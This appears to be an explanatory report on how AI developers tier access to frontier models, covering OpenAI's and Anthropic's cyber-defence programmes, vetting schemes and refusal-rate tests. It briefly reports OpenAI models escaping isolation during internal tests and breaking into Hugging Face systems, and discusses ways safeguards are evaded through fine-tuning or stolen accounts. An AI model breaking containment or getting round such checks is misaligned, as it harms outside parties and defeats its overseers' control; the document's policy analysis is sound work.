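# Who gets access to which AI capabilities: developers' tiered access schemes and the attempts to standardise them

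## What access to an AI model means and who seeks it

Access to an AI model means what a person or organisation can do with it, such as asking it questions, building products on it, studying how it works or changing it. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not offer all of that to everyone. A student, a bank's security team and a government laboratory may send the same request to the same model and get different responses, because the developer has set different limits for each. Developers have mostly drawn up these arrangements alone, and each has its own names for the levels of access and its own conditions of entry. Since June 2026, the US government has also been involved in some of the decisions.

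### Models, weights and safeguards

A model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a typed question, into a useful output. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without asking anyone.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers use the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive the outputs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, set out seven access options, from no outside access to the release of the weights, training data and code with no limits on use. They point out that most models called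 "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers don't release the training data and code. In February 2026 they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a capability that one company withholds today may appear in a downloadable model fairly soon.

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. A developer that does so can no longer refuse a user, watch for abuse or withdraw the model, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Schemes that give different people different levels of access therefore apply almost entirely to closed models.

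Developers safeguard closed models by training them to refuse certain requests, running automatic filters (classifiers) on inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for signs of misuse. A filter can also redirect a query to another model instead of blocking it. For example, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in June 2026, it routed queries about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

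Safeguards are hard to apply to dual-use capabilities, which serve both protective and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send it to find and repair flaws before shipping an update, while a thief who has copied the same code might send it to find a way in. A filter that reads only the text has to allow both requests or block both, and OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions of this sort have hindered good-faith work. To serve the programmer and refuse the thief, the AI developer has to find out something about the person asking.

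### Four things that "access" can mean

In the simplest sense, access to an AI model means having an account and getting answers. Users can lose even this access, as in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone.

Access can also mean use with fewer safeguards. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and described it as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The group could therefore get answers to more questions than the public could, from an equally capable model.

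For researchers and testers, access often means being able to inspect or alter a model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A person with black-box access can send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the reasoning text the model produces before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including to the gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the result. It also allows users to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples.

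Finally, early access means using a model before other people have it. The head start may be short. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Someone with one of these kinds of access may not have the others. An evaluator may get a model before the public does but see only its outputs. A security team using Mythos 5 meets fewer refusals, but Anthropic keeps the weights. A company that fine-tunes OpenAI's GPT-5 through the API changes how the model behaves without seeing the weights it has changed. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and study every weight, but gets the model no earlier than the rest of the public.

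For this reason, picturing access as a single scale from closed to open is risky. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, grant that the scale improved on the old choice between "open" and "closed", but they warn that it implies each additional component shared allows correspondingly more uses. They prefer to ask which part of a model a developer shares, what the recipient may do with it, and which group the recipient belongs to. They also observe that earlier research focused on what developers give the general public and neglected other recipients.

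### Who asks for access

Ordinary customers, from individuals to large firms, want a capable model that is available when they need it and does not refuse harmless requests. Security professionals want to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them, so they press for early access to strong models that refuse fewer requests.

Two groups of scientists want different kinds of access. Biologists want answers that filters against weapons work may block. When Mythos 5 launched, the trade publication VKTR reported that Anthropic planned to extend its trusted programmes to some life sciences researchers as well as to security organisations. Scientists who study AI want access to the model itself. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager interviewed some of these scientists and reviewed the literature. They found that lack of access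 often held research back. The kind of access that would have helped varied greatly between research areas, so a single "researcher" level would suit few of these scientists.

Independent evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. They want deep enough access, and enough information and time, to check the developer's claims themselves. Governments want to know what a new model can do before it becomes widely available, and some want a say in who else gets access.

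These groups overlap, since a government may be a customer for one purpose and a tester for another. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so they could assess its abilities and safeguards, according to SecurityBrief UK. One of the first questions on *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for OpenAI's current security programme, is whether the applicant is a government entity or working on behalf of one. Louise Marie Hurel's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, treats governments, evaluators and cyber defenders as three separate communities because AI companies have dealt with each differently.

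### Tiered access and three related terms

Writers on the subject use four terms that sound alike.

| Term | What the developer does | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Gives different groups different models, or the same model with different safeguards, according to set levels | Who gets what? |
| Staged release | Releases a model to successively wider groups over time | When? |
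| Structured access | Lets people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them its weights | Through what channel? |
| Differential access | Gives defenders a capability earlier, or in stronger form, than potential attackers | To whose advantage? |

Most other access schemes build on structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The paper's early example was GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that approved users could reach only through a web page or an API. Because users have to log in, the developer can vet them, limit what they do, and revoke access if a capability turns out to be dangerous.

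A developer cannot get the same control by publishing some of a model's files and keeping others. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Microsoft researchers published the model but left out the last piece of code for producing text. Users couldn't get any text from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Withholding the code therefore could not allow acceptable uses while blocking harmful ones. Shevlane adds that AI is dual-use at a second level, since people can modify a system designed purely for good ends. The developer then has to control modification as well as use, which is far easier while it keeps the weights on its own servers.

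Differential access is an aim, and tiers are only one way to reach it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of AI in cybersecurity, includes a scenario in which a developer has built a model that spots complex flaws in software. The developer selects and vets security researchers and open-source programmers, then lets them use the model on widely shared code before anyone else can. But for capabilities that carry little risk, the study recommends open release to everyone, combined with active help for defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt them.

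In a trusted access programme, a developer gives verified users capabilities that it withholds from the public. People use the terms "tiered", "structured" and "differential" access interchangeably, probably because the security programmes of 2026 are all three.

### From GPT-2 to the restrictions of 2026

OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in 2019 for its handling of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights). The company had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and within a few attempts it could produce a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but declined to publish the full model because it was concerned that people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It instead released a version with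 124 million parameters, less than a tenth of the size. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

The term originally referred to a family of models of growing size, released at intervals so that people had time to study each one. OpenAI combined this with what it called partnership-based sharing, and by August it had given four research institutions the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output.

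Some of their findings influenced OpenAI's last decision. People surveyed by the Cornell team rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury team, however, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI still published the weights. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other organisations had released larger models in the meantime.

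It is hard to say how much the nine-month delay achieved, because an absence of known misuse would be expected whether the precaution worked or the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the delay held back only those who lacked the skill or money to build their own.

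For the general public, the stages of GPT-2's release differed only in date and model size. Anyone could download each public version without giving a name or a reason. Only the partners got access because of who they were and what they planned to do with the model, and that advantage ended in November, when the full weights were released to everyone.

In 2026, developers restricted access by identity and purpose as well as by date. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day from the same underlying model, and which one a customer could use depended on who the customer was. Applicants to OpenAI's Daybreak programme must supply identification and describe their professional use of the model. In June 2026, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers whom the Trump administration had approved and spoke of wider availability within weeks, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI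 and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). For Mythos 5, Anthropic was working on a broader programme for vetted users but had no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A broader programme would still exclude anyone who failed the vetting.

Hurel sees the gatekeeping of 2026 as consolidating a practice that began with GPT-2. The resemblance is close for research partners, but less so for everyone else. People who wanted the full GPT-2 in February 2019 had to wait for it, whereas a penetration tester (a specialist who attacks systems with their owners' permission) whose application fails today may never get the version they need for their work.

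Kembery and colleagues fear that lax access decisions will let dangerous models spread irreversibly, and that overcautious ones will prevent valuable uses, delay safety research and concentrate power over AI in few hands. Developers do not always make these decisions themselves. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the US administration was dictating by July 2026 which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hurel objects to the lack of accountability for access tiers, not to the tiers themselves. This raises the questions of who should set the levels, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access.

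## How a developer decides who receives a capability

Before giving someone a capability, a developer needs to know how much damage it could do, who the person is, what they want it for, and how much control the developer will keep afterwards. No single one of these answers is enough to decide. A hospital's security team has a good reason to want access, but if its staff share one password, anyone who steals it gets everything the developer gave the hospital. A biologist with a clean record may want help with an experiment that almost nobody should attempt.

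Control over the setting, the easiest of these to overlook, covers the interface, the logs, the applicant's own security and how quickly the developer can cut someone off. Tight control can partly make up for a doubtful applicant or a dangerous capability, but it costs money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 added about 20% in computing overhead.

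### What developers have promised

Several large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and the precautions they will take. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, lists four levels of capability that call for extra precautions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The other two concern AI systems that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results, and systems that could automate the work of top research teams.

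If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic commits to running filters on it and keeping "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". This means there are at least two tiers of access, one of them exempt from some filters. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, lists access controls among the measures that Anthropic promises to take whatever its competitors do.

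The policy leaves most other questions about the trusted tier open. It does not define a trusted user or specify what evidence an applicant must produce or how to appeal against a refusal. The closest thing to a criterion is in an explicitly non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on a web page recording the policy's history. Under the plan, the company would judge prospective partners by their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their use of the model would be. This vetting would compensate for looser safeguards, for example when a partner needed them for safety testing.

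None of the four levels concerns cyberattacks, although Anthropic's best-known access decision of 2026 was to lift some of Mythos 5's safeguards for a small group of cyberdefenders. The policy doesn't forbid such decisions, but it deals only with catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to other rules. A security firm that Anthropic turns away therefore cannot cite a clause in the policy to show that it qualifies.

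The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision on deployment. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the underlying risk report only if the case for deployment relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks.

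OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, links safeguards to how capable a model is. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating requires stronger safeguards, but *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to offer Astra widely, while letting only a limited group of testers use its full power.

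Two weeks before that announcement, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because Astra had come close to the critical level. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since it wrote the old rules before any model had come that close. But a company that writes its own thresholds can change them as a model approaches them, and outsiders who planned around the old rules have no say in the change.

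*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) criticised developers for making access decisions ad hoc and with little evidence. OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for deciding who was trusted. Meta's chief executive had said the company would stop openly releasing models if their capabilities changed in a way that made this irresponsible, but Meta had not explained how it would decide when that had happened.

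### The Access Assessment Matrix

Kembery and Reed want each developer to publish a procedure for access decisions and commit to it in advance. To make the decisions easy to follow, they propose a table called the Access Assessment Matrix. Its columns list ways of accessing a model: a chat interface, an ordinary sampling API, a fine-tuning API, and downloaded weights. Its rows list groups of users, from governments and their AI safety institutes to the general public. Each cell gets one of three ratings: the evidence strongly suggests that this access would be safe and highly beneficial, the evidence suggests that the risks could outweigh the benefits, or the developer needs to do more research.

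To fill in the table, a developer first measures what people can do with the model through each kind of access. This includes testing how easily they can get round the safeguards, because a model that refuses a request in a chat window may comply after fine-tuning. The developer then assesses each group's goals, resources, time and skill at drawing out a model's abilities. Finally, it combines the two assessments in each cell, using a standard of evidence it set beforehand.

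When the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest letting the group use the model for a sustained period through a secure, closely monitored API. The developer should publish its decision and what would change it, and revisit the decision as the technology and its uses develop. They advise particular caution about downloadable weights.

Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them, and the developer is considering whom to give this capability with no cyber filters. Its tests show that the chat interface helps one person examine one program at a time, while the sampling API lets the same person scan thousands overnight. Fine-tuning removes the model's remaining refusals. Anyone with the weights can do all of this unobserved. The developer might then fill in the matrix as follows, though these ratings are invented:

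| Group | Chat interface | Sampling API | Fine-tuning API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and AI safety institutes | Grant | Grant | Research further | Research further |
| Trusted auditors and partners | Grant | Grant | Research further | Withhold |
| Research community | Research further | Research further | Withhold | Withhold |
| Public | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

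The research community's ratings are undecided because that row includes both an established university security laboratory and a student with a university email address. The developer could invite 20 laboratories to use the monitored API for three months, then split the row if the results justified it. The developer does not immediately mark the weights "grant" for governments because a theft from one institute would undo every "withhold" in the same column. The cells therefore depend on each other, which the table does not show.

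A more serious limitation is that the matrix omits safeguards. Its columns distinguish interfaces, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in which safeguards Anthropic has lifted. A developer that tiers access this way would need one matrix for the filtered model and another for the unfiltered one. In the filtered model's matrix, the public might well get "grant" for both chat and the sampling API. The matrix also omits the purpose of use, so it can't distinguish an auditor that wants to test its own client's network from one that wants to test somebody else's.

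Good evidence may also be scarce. Kembery and Reed expect that it will be hard to predict what malicious people with different resources could do, and they warn developers against making definitive statements based on sparse data. A developer that followed this advice could be close to launch with "research further" still in most cells of the matrix. If the company launched anyway, the matrix would at least show that it had done so without an answer.

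### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, objects that developers often restrict a capability because attackers could misuse it, without checking whether important defenders of computer systems could use it safely. Its theory of differential access, which covers only cybersecurity, gives developers three approaches to choose from.

"Promote Access" applies to modest capabilities and means open release, plus discounts, grants or technical help for defenders. "Manage Access" applies to medium and some higher risks, and gives more capability to users who pass checks. The institute reserves "Deny by Default" for extreme cases, such as a system that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a nation state. Even then, it wants a few defenders to benefit. For example, a government or developer could run the model itself and stage realistic attacks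 on other organisations' networks, so that those organisations learn their weaknesses without having access to the model.

The choice depends mainly on how capable the model is. The institute suggests measuring this on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). Level 2 corresponds to an apprentice with one to three years' experience and level 4 to an expert. The developer tests several areas of skill separately and uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5.

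The institute uses a model's skill as a stand-in for its risk, because risk also depends on factors that are hard to measure, such as how cheaply attackers could adopt the model. But a model that is very good at detecting intruders and poor at breaking in would score high and be restricted more than necessary, so the institute also asks developers to consider which skills are strong and which defenders need them. It also considers safeguards, because a developer can filter a very capable model until it is suitable for the public.

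The developer then rates defenders by maturity, meaning how secure they are and how readily they can adopt AI, and by criticality, meaning how much others depend on them. Microsoft and Cisco rate highly on both. Many power companies are critical but short of expertise, while independent security researchers are often mature but less critical. The institute would prioritise the two critical groups, then the researchers.

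It also recommends that every recipient of advanced capabilities meet a minimum security standard and have no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations. If applied strictly, these requirements would exclude some of the power and water companies that most need help. A developer could instead give the capability to a security firm that protects many such companies, so that they benefit without having to guard the access themselves. The institute acknowledges that without such measures, tiers can widen the gap between well-funded defenders and the rest.

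A sample scheme would give major software and security companies almost unrestricted use, including for clearly malicious operations. Smaller security firms and researchers could use the model to write code proving that a flaw is real, but could not get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else would use the model with its ordinary safeguards.

Admission takes three steps: application, authorisation and authentication. In the application, a defender asks for access and, for the higher levels, may have to explain the intended use and name the staff involved. During authorisation, the developer checks the organisation's legal status and security practices, and sometimes the backgrounds of individuals. It may limit access to a single task, such as finding and repairing the flaws in one piece of software. The institute suggests that an outside body could make this decision where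 the developer has a conflict of interest, for instance because the applicant is a competitor. Approved users then authenticate themselves every time they return. They might need a hardware security key or, for the most dangerous models, might have to work at a secured terminal in a controlled building. This step protects against someone who has stolen an approved firm's login.

### The argument for tiers, premise by premise

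The case for tiered access rests on the widely accepted premise that some capabilities are dual-use. Critics can argue that developers could often provide the beneficial use without the harmful one by building a narrower product. For example, a tool that took in a program and returned a repaired version would help programmers without writing an attack for anyone. If such tools met most defensive needs, developers would have far fewer people to vet.

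However, they wouldn't meet all needs. Penetration testers have to break into a system to show that a weakness matters. Even a repair can reveal a flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. The premise therefore holds, but perhaps for fewer capabilities than developers restrict.

The next premise, that filters cannot detect intent, is true of a filter that checks a single request, but a developer can use much more information. An account's activity over several weeks may reveal whose systems the user is probing. The developer can also ask a user to prove control of a website before testing it, for example by placing a particular file there. Anthropic's October 2024 plan included slower classifiers that would examine outputs in more depth after the model had produced them.

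Evidence of this kind may reveal more than a passport does, but much of it arrives late, when an attacker may already have the help they wanted. A careful attacker can also spread the work over many accounts. Filters therefore often cannot detect intent in time. This still supports checking people beforehand, but it also suggests that developers should keep monitoring those they have approved.

Tiering also relies on identity being evidence of intent, which is plausible on average. A known security firm has a reputation to lose, and a person banned under their real name cannot easily return. But the most dangerous applicants are also the best at looking respectable. An intelligence service can set up a convincing company, and a criminal can buy or steal an approved account. An honest, self-taught researcher with no employer, on the other hand, may look suspicious. How much a check reveals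 depends on how hard it is to fake, so it may work much less well against professionals than against amateurs.

Finally, the benefits of the checks must outweigh their drawbacks. The drawbacks include staff time, delays, the collection of personal data and the loss of work that rejected applicants could have done. The benefits depend on what a rejected attacker does next. If the attacker can download an equally capable model within a year, as the estimate by Bengio and colleagues suggests, the check only delays the harm.

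A delay is still valuable if defenders use the time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders a potentially temporary advantage. OpenAI sells access to defenders, so it has an interest in saying this, but the reasoning is sound for software that updates itself within days. It is much weaker for a power station's control system, which may go unpatched for years.

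### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a capability, and 50 of them are malicious. A check that stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 8% of the honest ones would admit 9,154 honest users and 5 malicious ones.

If a check admits 9,154 of 9,950 honest applicants and 5 of 50 malicious ones, giving access to those who pass is worthwhile as long as the harm one malicious user does is less than about 1,830 times the good one honest user does (9,154 ÷ 5). Without the check, all the applicants get in, and the limit is only 199 times (9,950 ÷ 50).

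The check multiplies the limit by 9.2 because honest applicants pass it 92% of the time and malicious applicants pass it 10% of the time. If malicious applicants learned to pass half the time, 25 of them would get in and the limit would fall to about 366.

The check also does some damage, since it turns away 796 honest people to stop 45 malicious ones. That is a good trade only if *h* is more than about 18 times *b*. Below that, the developer should admit everyone. This gives three ranges:

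| Policy | Honest users admitted | Malicious users admitted | Best policy when *h* is |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Admit everyone | 9,950 | 50 | less than about 18 times *b* |
| Check applicants | 9,154 | 5 | about 18 to 1,830 times *b* |
| Admit nobody | 0 | 0 | more than about 1,830 times *b* |

The three ranges roughly match the institute's three approaches, although "Deny by Default" normally still allows a few defenders access. The example also shows why the same check can be too strict for one capability and too weak for another.

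This calculation leaves out a lot. Adding the cost of the checks changes little. If each one costs a twentieth of *b*, checking is best between about 29 and 1,730 times *b*. Repeated applications matter more. Someone with a 10% chance of passing who can reapply under new names, with the same chance each time, will probably get in within seven attempts. Someone who would misuse the capability can also get hold of an account after the developer has approved it.

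Averages are also misleading. One of the five malicious users might be a bored teenager and another a team that could shut down a hospital network, so the number admitted is a poor measure of the likely harm. The 796 rejected people may mostly be independent researchers or people working in countries whose documents the developer cannot verify, in which case the same groups lose access every time.

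Both *b* and *h* should count only what the restricted capability adds, because rejected applicants can still use the public model, an open-weight model or another developer's product. The two quantities also affect each other, because attackers can't exploit flaws that honest users have already repaired.

In practice, the developer doesn't know most of these numbers. It can count the applicants it rejects, but not the malicious ones it admits until they do something noticeable. It also earns money from each customer, while much of the harm from a cyberattack falls on people who have never dealt with the company. Kembery and Reed warn that a developer may prefer an arrangement that brings in more paying customers even if it makes malicious users more capable.

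### Releasing a model to nobody

A developer can also delay a release because it judges that no check or filter is good enough yet. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

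It makes sense that weak classifiers would hold up general release in particular, because a developer knows little about most members of the public and has to rely on filters. It can vet a small group and watch it closely. Some people outside Anthropic still have access to its models despite the pause. According to Johnson, evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside the company with "employee-like access".

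The pause on general release has no stated end date. Johnson's article treats it as part of a six-week delay, but that delay applies to training. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. According to a passage of the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended.

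Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on developers' choices, including whether they are willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's policy allows it to withhold a model but rarely requires it to. For example, the company must delay deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

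A developer can also withhold a model only briefly. OpenAI paused Astra in August 2026 after the model triggered safety protocols, and released it about a month later, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

A model can cause harm outside the company that developed it even if it has no outside users. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. A developer that keeps a model to itself therefore still has to decide which employees may use it, with which safeguards and under what supervision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests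 and close monitoring.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy raises another objection to withholding, which it calls an "offensive overhang". Defenders who cannot use the latest capabilities will be unprepared when an attacker steals such a model or a hostile state builds one. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer that withholds a model therefore probably gains only months, in which it can improve its filters, as Anthropic says it is doing, and let selected defenders start on repairs. Anthropic itself will judge when its classifiers are good enough to end the pause.

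## The levels of access that OpenAI and Anthropic offer for security work

OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up levels of access, which both call tiers, for people who protect computer systems. These lie between the models that everyone can use and the ones that nobody outside the company can use. A tier is defined by the models it includes, the tasks users may carry out with them, the people or organisations that can qualify, and the safeguards that stay on. A developer that changes any of these has made a different tier, even if it keeps the old name.

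The tasks that a tier permits are set by a rule that the user agrees to, and the safeguards don't enforce that rule perfectly. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for the company's current scheme, approved users may still meet refusals and blocks on work that their tier allows. A user in a high tier might also get help with an attack that the rules forbid, because the model cannot verify whether, for example, a bank has agreed to a test of its network.

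Safeguards can also vary by model within one tier. Users in OpenAI's lower tier get fewer refusals than the public from GPT-6 Sol, but face the same safeguards as the public on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

### Invited partners and open applications

Anthropic first gave access only to organisations it had chosen. In April 2026, its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had already used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

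On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a wider release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse of the model's cyber skills. It had not yet developed them and knew of no other developer that had.

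An invitation list suits a developer in that position because the developer can start with the organisations whose software matters most. But an organisation that Anthropic overlooked had no published standard it could meet to get access. Open-source maintainers were a partial exception, since they could ask for access through a separate programme.

OpenAI lets anyone apply for access and decides who gets it. In *Daybreak securing the world*, OpenAI argued that the best defensive capabilities should not be limited to a few organisations, because nearly everyone depends on software that needs protecting. The company still has a lot of discretion over approval, which a contract or purchase does not guarantee.

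### How OpenAI arrived at Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The scheme let verified defenders use the company's ordinary models with fewer refusals. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of four cybersecurity models it released in 2026, and also required users to apply for access to it.

By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with more precise filters, for jobs such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works. A smaller group of critical infrastructure defenders got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and similar work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not intend it to be much more capable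 than GPT-5.5.

The top level of OpenAI's scheme started as a more permissive copy of the public model, but over the summer it began to offer extra skill too. In June, OpenAI released a more capable version of its cyber model, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In August it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained both to refuse less and to be better at specialised tasks such as finding unknown flaws.

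OpenAI reorganised the scheme at the same time. Many defenders had been facing high refusal rates on the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The new scheme, part of the company's Daybreak suite of security products, had two tiers above the public one. Daybreak Blue offered general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for defensive work. Daybreak Red offered the specialised cyber models for vulnerability research, security testing and proving that a flaw is exploitable.

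When it launched, Blue removed the filters that OpenAI runs around GPT-5.6 Sol to screen cybersecurity requests, but not the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model. Red used a differently trained model instead.

### The same request at different levels

OpenAI has published examples of how its models answer the same request at different access levels. In an example from May, the request was for a working demonstration of a publicly known flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either triggered a warning or declined, and offered safer help such as a tool to check which systems were affected. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the demonstration and instructions for using it.

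OpenAI then asked for a test of the demonstration on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and suggested ways for an organisation to check its own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the test and reported that it had tried the method successfully on a practice service.

The second request named a website but included no evidence that its owner had agreed to the test. At the highest level, the model therefore relied on the checks OpenAI had made before granting access and on the user's promise to test only authorised systems. Neither would stop someone who was using a stolen account.

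In August OpenAI measured the differences with a test of its own, which it described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The test consisted of requests for advanced work, such as getting round a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The company counted how often each model did as it was asked:

| Model and level | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
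| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Moving from the public level to Blue made almost no difference on these requests, because the model's training still led it to refuse them after OpenAI had switched off the filters. OpenAI picked requests of the kind that Red exists for, so the test shows the limits of what Blue allowed but doesn't measure how much it helped with everyday defence.

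GPT-5.5-Cyber refused more than four in ten requests, even from people whom OpenAI had already approved for its most permissive model. Researchers had complained about these refusals, and OpenAI presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as its response.

The higher tier's model was better at only some tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. On a harder version of that task, Sol did best within the usual limit of 300 steps, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Sol also scored higher on finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributed this to the cyber model sometimes producing shorter, less detailed reports. So in August, a team that mostly reviewed code and reported problems may have lost little by staying in Blue.

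### Daybreak at the end of November

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra and has the same "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that an early research campaign with the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity.

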